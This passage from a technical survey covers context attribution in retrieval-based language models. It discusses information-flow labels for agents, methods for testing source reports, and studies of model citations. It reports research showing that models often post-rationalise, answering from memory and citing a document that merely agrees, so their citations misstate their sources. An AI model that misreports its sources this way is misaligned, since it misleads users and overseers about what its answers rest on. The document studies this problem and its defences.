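| Retrieval from the authors' articles | 7.78 | 7.49 | 7.77 | 8.00 |
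| Retrieval from the authors' other articles | 9.50 | 10.4 | – | – |
| Retrieval from a random author's articles | 10.7 | 12.6 | – | – |

Retrieval did best, but the authors' articles it could search included the main text of the article whose abstract GPT-3 was predicting. Removing that article, which is closer to the situation of someone starting a new document, reduced the improvement on the Elsevier set from 2.7 points to about 1. The comparison with the per-author models is fairer because they had trained on the same articles that the retriever could search.

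Fine-tuning on everything barely helped with Elsevier and made the arXiv results worse. This may be partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service required pairs of prompts and completions, so Wutschitz and colleagues had to train GPT-3 to predict the next sentence instead of continuous text. They also trained without differential privacy, and adding it would probably have made the results even worse. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the perplexities are weak evidence of how the designs would compare if they used current models, but the guarantees are the same for any model.

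### Who may see the answer

Labels also determine who else may see an output. A person may see it only if they may read every item in its source set, so the permitted readers are the intersection of the items' labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to agents, programs in which a model can take actions such as sending email. Before the agent sends anything, a separate check confirms that every recipient is a permitted reader.

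If a system could guarantee only D_U, the rule would often leave Ana as the only permitted reader, because D_U includes her private notes. Suppose instead that the retriever gave the assistant only the minutes, the client's message and the budget. Only Ana and Ben are allowed to read all three, so Ana can't send the draft to Chloe. If a test then shows that the minutes and the message are a source set without the budget, Chloe becomes a permitted reader, but Dev doesn't, because he isn't allowed to read the client's message.

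Sending Chloe the draft is safe because she could have got the same one by running the assistant on files she can already open. This holds only if the two outputs are identical. If the test allowed for small differences, Ana should generate the draft again without the budget and send that version. She could also avoid the problem by asking on behalf of both herself and Chloe from the start, so that the retriever searches only files both may read, though the draft might then lack something useful from the budget.

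Labels can also record trust by listing who could have written or changed each item. The draft's label is then the union of the labels in its source set, because anyone who could have tampered with one of those items could have influenced the draft. Removing an unused item from the source set shortens the list of people Ana has to trust.

Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too strict for agents. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and emails one of two suppliers depending on what it finds. The supplier who gets the email learns something about the file even if the message is harmless. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid almost every action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee that stops confidential content from flowing directly into what outsiders receive but allows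 some information to leak through the agent's choices.

### How much of the supplied text goes unused

Costa and colleagues know of no precise way to follow labels through a language model, so their system gives each response the combined labels of everything in the model's context. This is safe but often stricter than necessary. In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues examined prompts from 2,103 families of open-source software repositories and found that 12–14% of the values that programs insert into these prompts don't reach the output. Labels from such values needlessly restrict who can see the output, a problem known as label creep.

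An inserted value can be an entire document, and it counts as reaching the output even if the model used only one sentence of it. The unused share is therefore much larger when counted in sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from the contexts of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and called a sentence relevant to a statement if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. They tested 1,000 news articles, from a dataset averaging 32 sentences per article, and 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pages, which averaged 103 sentences. For most statements, only a handful of sentences were relevant. This method can miss duplicated sentences, because removing one copy leaves the other in place, but duplicates are unlikely to make up most of a page of about 100 sentences.

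Whole retrieved documents often have little or no effect on a model's output too. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) gave three open models ten short documents per question and estimated each document's influence by varying which documents the model received. Influence was close to all or nothing, with a few documents well above the rest. The retriever's top-ranked document was missing from the three most influential for 16% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the retriever, the model and the question set. If ranking were unrelated to influence, the expected figure would be 70%, so in the worst cases the top-ranked document was no more likely to be among the three most influential than one picked at random.

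## How to test whether a source report is right

A company that wants a smaller source set than its system's design guarantees has to rely on an estimate, such as the influence scores in Randl and colleagues' study. The estimate may be wrong, and there is usually no record of what the model used. Testers can check the estimate by building cases where they already know the answer, by changing the input to see whether the output changes as the report implies, or by asking someone to judge.

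### Planting the answer

The four documents about two people's personal details come from a test of the first kind. Siddiqui and colleagues invented 128 such documents, wrote 64 questions, and gave the model 14 documents for each question, including all the necessary ones. The model can't have learned invented records in training, so the researchers know the minimal source sets. A method has to find these sets among the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of the 14 documents.

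Let T be the collection of true minimal sets and P the collection that a method reports. Exact match is 1 if P and T are identical and 0 otherwise. The other two measures give partial credit:

precision = |P ∩ T| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ T| / |T|

In the four-document example, T contains {A, D} and {A, B, C}. If a method reports {A, D} and {A, B}, precision and recall are both 0.5. The set {A, B} counts as wrong, although it is missing only one document. If we instead count individual documents, {A, B} has a precision of 1 and a recall of two thirds compared with {A, B, C}.

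The planted sets are correct only when the model's answer is correct. If the model gets a date wrong, the sets may not reproduce what it wrote. Siddiqui and colleagues saw this in 20 conversations in which an agent did not need an untrusted document. Their method recognised that the document was unnecessary in all 20 when tracing the correct answer, but in only 17 when tracing the answer of a small Llama 2 model.

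Planted falsehoods can also show which passage an answer came from. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses passages that contradict what a model learned in training. One passage puts the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara, and another puts them in Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", it almost certainly used the first passage.

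A planted test can be too easy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, mixed two documents that contained answers with others that didn't. They scored each method by how often it ranked a document with an answer above one without, so 0.5 is chance. Their first test mostly measured whether a method could recognise the topic, because most of its 24 documents were about unrelated topics. Comparing each document with the question scored close to 1, while leave-one-out ablation scored 0.83. The researchers then used distractors that were about the question but didn't answer it. With three documents, two standard measures of similarity to the question fell to 0.44 and 0.48, while ablation scored 0.88.

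The answer key also has to include every copy of a fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that about a fifth of the questions checked in a collection of long documents had a copy of a needed fact outside the marked location. When a copy was on another page, scoring only the marked page understated how often search methods ranked a correct page first by 13 to 24 percentage points.

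### Removing the reported items, or keeping only them

Removal and sufficiency tests need no answer key. Let S be the reported items, C the full context, Q the request and R the response. Two differences in log-probability test the report:

removal drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without S, Q)

sufficiency gap = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | S, Q)

A good report has a large removal drop and a small sufficiency gap. If a method gives scores instead of a list, S can be its k highest-scored items. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the removal drop for this S the top-k log-probability drop. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages both measures over several values of k, so the result doesn't depend on a single k.

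It is hard to tell whether a sufficiency gap is small without knowing how well the model does with no documents. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore puts the result on a scale between the empty context and the full one:

share retained = [log p(R | S, Q) − log p(R | nothing, Q)] / [log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | nothing, Q)]

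Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. If the model can give the answer without the sources, the denominator is close to zero and the share means little.

### Predicting the effect of removals

A set of scores also makes predictions about combinations of items. The linear datamodeling score tests these predictions. The tester removes several random subsets, and for each one adds up the scores of the items that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. With n removals and no ties, it is

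ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a removal's predicted and actual rank. The score is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose the correct answer about the two people has a log-probability of −1 given all four documents. Having to guess a social security number lowers this by 20, and having to guess a date of birth lowers it by 10. The model is also slightly surer of a fact that it reads twice, so losing one of two copies costs 0.4 for a number and 0.2 for a date. Leave-one-out ablation then gives these scores:

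- A: 30
- B: 0.4
- C: 0.2
- D: 0.6

There are six ways to remove two of the four documents.

| Removed | Kept | Sum of kept scores | Actual log-probability | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | A, D | 30.6 | −1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| C, D | A, B | 30.4 | −11.4 | 2 | 2 |
| B, D | A, C | 30.2 | −21.2 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C | B, D | 1.0 | −31.2 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B | C, D | 0.8 | −31.4 | 5 | 5 |
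| A, D | B, C | 0.6 | −31.6 | 6 | 6 |

Every d is zero, so the correlation is 1. If a method had swapped the scores of B and C, four predicted ranks would be off by one, and the correlation would be 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

The correlation is perfect despite a large error in the scores, because it depends only on the order of the effects. The predicted effect of removing C and D together is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, but the actual effect is 10.4, since person 2's date of birth is then gone. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding up individual scores can also discard the items' joint effects.

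Suppose the method reports every document with a score above 1, which is only A. Removing A lowers the log-probability by 30, so the report easily passes the removal test. But if the model has only A, it must guess both of person 2's details, and the log-probability is again −31. With no documents it would be −61, so A alone provides only half of the full context's gain in log-probability, and the report fails the sufficiency test. A and D together provide 99% of that gain. The removal test barely distinguishes the two reports, because removing both A and D lowers the log-probability by 30.6, compared with 30 for A alone.

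The opposite can happen too. Trinh and colleagues measured how many multiple-choice cybersecurity questions a model answered correctly with different parts of its context. They used scores from TracLLM, a removal-based attribution method. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the three highest-scored of six passages alone recovered all of the improvement from the full context. Yet removing those three lost only 44% of the improvement, because the other passages could partly replace them.

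Removal tests favour methods that work by removal. Leave-one-out ablation gives the largest possible top-1 drop by definition. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own method, ContextCite, fits its scores to the effects of random removals, which is close to what the linear datamodeling score measures. With Qwen3-32B, ContextCite had a higher linear datamodeling score than TracLLM on all three of Trinh and colleagues' main datasets. But TracLLM did better on their cybersecurity questions, where they combined sufficiency and removal tests and counted correct answers. For training data, each removal strictly requires retraining the model, and *Bergson* (2026) puts the number of runs needed for the linear datamodeling score in the hundreds.

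### When removal misleads

Removing text can produce a prompt unlike anything the model normally sees. Suppose a prompt refers to several documents, but only one sentence from them remains. The model may ask for the rest instead of answering, so the probability of the original answer falls even if that sentence contains all the information needed. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that measured importance can reflect a model's behaviour on "impossible and/or nonsensical inputs". *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training models on inputs with parts missing, but someone checking a report on a commercial model can't train it that way.

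An easier option is to replace the removed text with neutral text of the same length. Liu and colleagues tried this with whole documents. The documents scored highest by deletion covered 14.4 percentage points more of the planted answer set than a random ranking did, and those scored highest by replacement covered 13.4 points more, so the shift in position that deletion causes probably mattered little. Removing single sentences may be more of a problem, because nearby sentences often refer to them.

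Duplicates cause larger errors. Yuan and colleagues covered the marked location of a fact in documents that also stated it elsewhere. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after this but became wrong once the researchers covered every known copy. Covering only the marked location would therefore have missed the dependence in about half of these cases. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but even the lowest plausible figure for any model was above 22%.

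A tester can reduce this problem by finding copies and removing them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model state the fact in a passage, search the document for other places that stated it, and check each one. Covering everything the model found closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all the known copies. Covering every passage that contained the same number or phrase worked at least as well but covered three times as much text, most of it unrelated to the fact.

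Removing an item also reveals little when the model is almost certain to give the same response with or without it. If the response has a probability of at least 0.99 in both cases, removing the item can't change the response's log-probability by more than about 0.01. This is common when the model has already learned the answer.

If the tester generates a new answer after each removal, some changes will be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, switched between right and wrong answers on 3% of Yuan and colleagues' comparison questions when they gave it the same input twice. The tester should therefore run the full context several times first, to see how often the answer changes with nothing removed.

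Keeping the original answer fixed and computing only its probability avoids most of this noise. This choice matters even when comparing scores between answers. When Liu and colleagues had the model write a new answer for each context size, up to 37% of the documents that contained no answer passed the threshold for being counted as used. With a fixed answer, the rate stayed close to the intended level. Some of those documents may really have affected the new answers, though, since an irrelevant document can still make an answer longer or more cautious.

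### Asking people or models to judge

Asking a judge also works for systems nobody can rerun. In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues had three language models from different companies judge whether each inserted text reached the output. The models then saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers over up to three rounds, and the majority answer became the label. Before this discussion, their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. On 200 cases that two of the researchers also labelled, agreement among all five judges was 0.74.

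Such agreement shows that the judges apply the same rules, but the rules may not match what the tester wants to know. Under these rules, a refusal doesn't count as using the text that prompted it, so a method that correctly names the file behind a refusal is marked wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their accuracy figures as relative to the labelling rules.

Weak judges are a more basic problem. Qwen3-8B labeled the text as used in more than 98% of cases, when the true figure was about 87%. With so many used texts, a judge that labeled every text as used would be right most of the time without being able to tell used texts from unused ones. Xu and colleagues therefore compute an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, separately for used and unused texts, and average the two. By this measure, labeling every text as used scores about 47 out of 100.

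### Misses and pruning

A report's miss rate is the share of items used by the output that the report leaves out, which equals one minus recall. Its pruning ratio is the share of unused items that it leaves out. Both are 0% for a report that lists every item and 100% for an empty report. When a method scores items, raising the cutoff for inclusion usually increases both.

Suppose an assistant receives 100 passages and uses five. One report lists 30 passages, including all five. Its miss rate is 0%, and its pruning ratio is 74% because it leaves out 70 of the 95 unused passages, but its precision is 17%. Another report lists four passages, all of which the assistant used. Its precision and pruning ratio are both 100%, but its miss rate is 20%.

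If Ana only wants to check the launch date, she will prefer the second report, because she would have to read 25 irrelevant passages in the first. If she is deciding whether Chloe may see the draft, the second report is dangerous, because the passage it leaves out may come from the confidential budget. The extra passages in the first report might stop her from sending a harmless draft, but they can't cause a leak.

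A low miss rate in a small test is not enough to support a safety decision. Xu and colleagues planted unique names, numbers and web addresses in prompts, and counted a value as used if the model repeated it word for word. Their method found all 100 proven uses for one model. A method with a true miss rate of 3% would still find all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test rules out only miss rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss. The test also covers only copied text, which is probably the easiest kind of use to detect.

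Xu and colleagues limit the probability that a report leaves out a randomly chosen item to at most α, for example 1%. The item is chosen by picking at random a place where a program calls a language model, and then one of the items that the outputs there used. This limit is an average, so misses may still be frequent for some kinds of request. It also applies to one item at a time, so the chance of missing at least one item can be higher. If misses are independent and each has a probability of 1%, a report on a draft that used ten items has almost a 10% chance of leaving out at least one.

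The bound also assumes that future requests resemble the ones used to set it, and someone who plants a malicious document has a strong incentive to make it unusual. Siddiqui and colleagues' system rewrites the answer using only the permitted documents, which is safer when even one miss would be unacceptable. A mistake in the report can then make the new answer worse, but forbidden documents can't affect it.

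## Asking the model to cite its sources

The quickest way to get a source report is to ask the model for one. Many assistants already follow each sentence with a bracketed number that refers to a document. The model generates this number like the rest of its text, by predicting the next token, and usually nothing in the system's design ensures that the number matches the document that led to the sentence.

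### How the citations get there

The simplest method is to number the retrieved passages and prompt the model to end each statement with the number of a passage that supports it. This works badly with small models unless developers also fine-tune them on well-cited answers. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for how well citations support statements about long documents. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7 out of 100 with prompting alone, and a version fine-tuned on cited answers scored 73.8. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 65.6 with prompting.

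A system can also write the whole answer first and then look for documents that match each sentence. These citations can't record what the model used, because the search starts only after the model has finished. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing while writing and found a trade-off between how much of an answer gets citations and how many of the citations are correct. Retrieval quality mattered most in both approaches.

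### Scoring support

Most evaluations ask whether the cited document supports the statement. In 2023, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues turned this into a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets the standard if a reader could truthfully put "According to this document" in front of it. At first people made these judgments, but researchers later automated them with entailment models, which predict whether one text implies another.

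*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for cited answers. According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), ALCE's citation recall measures whether the passages cited for a sentence together support it. Citation precision penalises irrelevant citations, which the benchmark finds by removing one cited passage and checking whether the others still support the sentence. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

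Suppose Ana's draft has two sentences. The first gives the new launch date and the reason for it, and cites the minutes for the date, a message for the reason, and the budget, which mentions neither. The second has no citation. Citations support one of the two sentences, so recall is 1/2. Two of the three citations are relevant, so precision is 2/3, and F1 is about 0.57.

In the early ALCE results listed in *FineRef* (2026), ChatGPT scored 73.1 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and 50.5 on ELI5, which asks for simple explanations. GPT-4 scored lower on both, with 71.9 and 46.9. On a related measure, *CAGE* (2026), which pairs GPT-5.5 with a one-billion-weight Llama model, reports 73.8 on ASQA and 42.9 on ELI5.

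Recent tests use harder material and use language models to judge whether the sources support the statements. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. More searching made support worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, both of which have since been replaced by newer models.

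These figures depend heavily on the scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of their questions, has its own scoring method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports the benchmark's results as 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

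Accurate answers can also have poor citations. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions, each about a single scientific paper, and required them to quote the passages they relied on. The models averaged between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy, yet 15% to 30% of their quotations did not appear in the paper, even allowing for errors in extracting text from the PDF.

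Models that judge whether a source supports a claim also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as judges of factual support, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. Legal citations are especially hard to check when the cited case is right but the passage is wrong. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on court opinions, and they caught only 37% to 61% of the hardest errors of this kind. They often missed these errors because they accepted a passage as support when it was only on the same topic.

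### Citing a document the model didn't need

Even a perfect check that a document supports a statement cannot show whether the model used the document. Like the medical assistant in the earlier example, the model may have answered from memory and then found a document that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation, and counts a citation as faithful only if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

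Their paper is the usual source for the claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised. The experiment used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for retrieval, and questions that people had typed into a search engine. The model first answered each question from five passages. The researchers then took a phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered passage for that phrase.

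It did so in 57% of cases when the altered passage was one the model had identified as relevant but hadn't cited, 55% when the model had cited the passage for something else, and 12% (116 of 936) when the passage was random. These percentages cover only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

The 57% therefore measures how often Command R+ cited a passage containing a planted phrase, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. The model can also cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered passage alongside the original one rather than in place of it. The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted phrase.

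### The test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with such a control. For each sentence, they copied four consecutive words from the model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation of the altered passage had to replace the original one.

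In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

The control for this version of the test was the original prompt, without the four planted words. The model always picks its most probable token, so without those words it repeats its original answer, which doesn't cite the passage. Any change of citation is therefore an effect of the planted words. The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planted words, the rate of citing such a passage anywhere in the answer was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited. With planted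 words, the rate was 79% to 90%.

The table shows how often the citation moved to a previously uncited passage. Other researchers trained the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
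| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. Training on correct answers did not detectably improve faithfulness, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because the training never penalised a wrong citation. However, the test would probably have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points. It also gave every model the same five passages, although the agents had learned to search for their own.

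A moved citation shows that matching words can outweigh a better source. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read the answer in the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, because the model could have already known the answer and correctly picked the passage that agrees with it. So the one-in-seven figure measures how fragile the citations are, and the share that misreport the source could be higher or lower. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

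### Answers from memory with citations attached

The swap test by Abbas and colleagues is more direct, because a model that still writes the true date when the passages give a false one probably recalled it. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest, with half a billion weights, to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion.

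The four larger models cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as for claims that followed the passages. A citation therefore isn't a reliable sign that the model used a document.

Small leaks can distort such a test. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the dates in the passages but not in their titles, so the true year could still appear in a heading like "2016 Summer Olympics". When they also changed the titles and dropped questions that contained the value, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. Even the corrected rates may be too high, since a model that rejects an implausible date may still have relied on the original passage.

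Abbas and colleagues then used four entailment models to try to detect the claims made from memory, and the results were close to chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is true of ordinary passages, and no support check can detect the problem there. But in this test the researchers had removed the true value from every passage, so the failure is probably due to weak entailment models, since a careful reader could have noticed that the cited passage gave a different date.

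### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see what triggers a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answers it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the answer, they compared the model's scores for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one.

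They then used activation patching, which copies some of the model's intermediate values from one run into the other. If copying a value from the run with the relevant document makes a citation more likely in the other run, that value helps to trigger citations.

One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but the values at this word differ because in one run the model has already processed "Uganda" in the document. Changing these values could restore or break the citation. Later layers add further checks, and citing requires many components to work together. Disrupting a single component in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring any one component usually brought back only 10% to 30%.

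The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss take this as a sign that whether the model cites a document may depend on matching names, separately from how it finds the answer. If so, the model could produce "Kampala" from its training and still cite the document because both texts mention Uganda.

The evidence for this separation is incomplete. The researchers didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Also, the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the model could identify the relevant one just by matching names. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital.

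Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the components that citations depend on most by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On harder questions that required several documents, a 20% boost raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. Developers can therefore make a model cite more or less often, but that doesn't make its citations faithful.

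### Rewarding citations that affect the answer

Since training on correct answers doesn't improve citations, developers could reward faithful citation directly. Chuang and colleagues do this with ablation. For a statement r, let E be the sentences it cites, C the full context and Q the request. The reward is

log p(r | E, Q) − log p(r | C without E, Q)

This equals the removal drop minus the sufficiency gap, since the full-context term cancels out. It is high when the model is likely to write the statement given only the cited text and unlikely to write it without that text.

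Suppose Ana's sentence about May has a log-probability of −1.7 with only the minutes and −8.5 with everything except the minutes. Citing the minutes earns 6.8. If the log-probability is −8.7 with only the budget and −1.6 with everything else, citing the budget earns −7.1.

The model writes a statement and then proposes ten citations for it, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. To avoid repeating this for every answer, Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the selected citations over its original ones. The selected citations tended to be longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more text. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the original citations until the lengths matched. Without this step, F1 on one set of questions was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

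Across five sets of questions, choosing the best of ten citations raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, training instead raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o computed these scores by judging whether the cited text supported the statements, so they show that rewarding influence improves support, but not whether the model became more likely to cite the text it had used.

The reward also has little effect when the model knows the answer, because both terms are nearly equal and every citation earns about zero. It therefore doesn't discourage unnecessary citations. Abbas and colleagues tested how well each of the two parts of the reward distinguished between claims from memory and claims that followed the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the removal drop averaged 0.59 and the sufficiency measure 0.67.

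Duplicates, such as the minutes and the forwarded message with the same news, create a different problem, because citing only one earns almost no reward while citing both earns a high one. Citing both helps someone trace where the date could have come from, but someone who only wants to check the date needs just one.

Later work uses similar rewards. *REFACT* (2026) uses a sufficiency test, rewarding a model when the facts it cites are enough to answer the question. This gave the best average results for both model sizes it tried. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to cite table cells. Without the faithfulness reward, a Qwen model's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117, though its answers stayed as good as before. Its citations still looked correct but were essentially random. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their planted words in training and penalising a model whenever its citation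 follows them, but they haven't tried it.

### When the model's own citations are enough

Citations that the model writes itself add only a few tokens to the output, whereas ContextCite needs 32 to 256 runs of the model for each statement. They also work with commercial models that don't provide their probabilities, and readers already know how to use them. A list of citations that is too unreliable to be the final report can still serve as a baseline for methods that search for a smaller set of documents.

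Ana needs only support to check the launch date, so she can open the cited minutes and look. A program can also check that a quotation appears in the cited document, as Imran and Solanky's does. In Abbas and colleagues' test, when the larger models followed the passages and gave a citation, the cited passage contained the value 86% to 99.5% of the time. The main danger is that Ana won't look, because a citation can make a wrong statement seem more trustworthy.

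Citations are much less useful for deciding whether Chloe may see the draft, because that depends on the documents the model used but didn't cite. The same four models gave no citation for 2% to 7% of the claims that followed the passages. When two documents support a statement, which one the model cites can depend on how they are presented, as *CITECHOICE* (2026) found for search assistants. The model might therefore take the date from a confidential file and cite a public one that gives the same date.

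## Finding a smallest sufficient set of documents by re-running the model

Since a model's citations can leave out documents that the answer depended on, a safer way to find a source set is to run the model again with fewer documents. The most thorough method tries every subset of the K retrieved documents. A program computes the probability of the original answer given each subset, then lists the smallest subsets that leave the answer about as likely as before. There are 2^K subsets, which is 32 for five documents, 1,024 for ten and 16,384 for fourteen. At one second per run, fourteen documents would take four and a half hours and twenty would take twelve days.

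### Searching by label

If Ana only wants to know who may see her draft, most of these subsets don't matter. Removing one public file out of ten leaves the draft's label as it was. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore remove documents in groups, according to their labels:

1. The model writes its answer from all the retrieved documents, and the program works out their combined label.
2. The program picks a label that is one step more permissive and keeps only the documents that this label allows.
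3. It scores the original answer using only those documents. The score, or utility U, is the negative perplexity. The smaller context S passes if U is lower than with the full context by no more than the tolerance λ.
4. If S passes, the program tries the labels one step below it. If S fails, the program ignores everything below it.
5. The program reports each label that passed and has no passing label directly below it.

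Suppose Ana's draft has a perplexity of 1.30 given the minutes, the client's message and the budget, and λ is 0.2. Only Ana and Ben may read the budget, so the program removes it first. The perplexity rises to 1.34, which passes, and Chloe becomes a permitted reader. Removing the message as well would let Dev see the draft, but it would raise the perplexity to 1.90, so the search stops after two scoring runs. Each run compares the smaller context with the full one, so small losses can't build up from step to step.

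With only two labels, such as confidential and public, the search needs only one scoring run. It is slowest when every document has its own label, because each subset may then have a different combined label. The search would score 12 of the 15 smaller subsets in the example of four documents about two people.

Grouping by label also makes the result less precise. If an answer depends on two of thirty public files and none of the confidential ones, the search returns all thirty. Ana learns that she can share the draft, but not which files to check for the date.

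### When an extra document does harm

The search skips everything below a failed label because it assumes that utility is monotonic, meaning that adding documents never lowers it:

if S ⊆ S′, then U(S) ≤ U(S′)

If this assumption is true and S′ fails the test, every smaller set inside S′ also fails, so the search can skip those sets without missing one that passes. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the search then finds all the minimal labels. Without the assumption, every label that the search reports after removing documents has still passed the test, but the search can miss a more permissive label.

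For example, suppose that, of the three messages about the launch, only Ana and Ben may read "Final decision: May", Chloe may also read "Scrap that, we're keeping March", and Chloe and Dev may both read "The launch moves to May". When the program removes the final decision, the model's answer changes to March, so the program stops. It never tests the oldest message alone, which would have passed. Here the miss is lucky, because the oldest message was out of date when the model wrote its original answer.

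Adding documents often makes answers worse. *CORG* (2025) added different kinds of text to the context of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Duplicates had little effect, and distracting passages lowered performance slightly. Ambiguous passages and passages with altered facts lowered it the most. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) trained small models to look up values in lists of invented records. On lists four times as long as those in training, the models found the right value 32% of the time. When a separate program chose a tenth of the list and hid the rest, they found it 73% of the time.

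### Writing the answer again

The search may therefore make mistakes, and if the tolerance is too loose, it may drop a document that the answer needs. For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues' system runs the model again with only the documents that the new label allows, and returns the new answer with that label rather than attaching the label to the original answer.

If the budget isn't in the prompt, the model can't copy anything from it. The report is then true of the new answer even if the search was wrong about the old one or a planted document misled it. Suppose the budget is the only file that gives the new price, and the search drops that file because the price is one token in a hundred and barely affects the average. The new draft will have no price or a wrong one, so it may be useless to Ana, but it won't give Chloe the budget's figure.

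The guarantee doesn't cover the original draft. If Ana pastes a sentence from it into the new version, that sentence may still depend on the budget. The guarantee also requires correct labels. The model's weights and Ana's request remain possible sources, as in any retrieval system.

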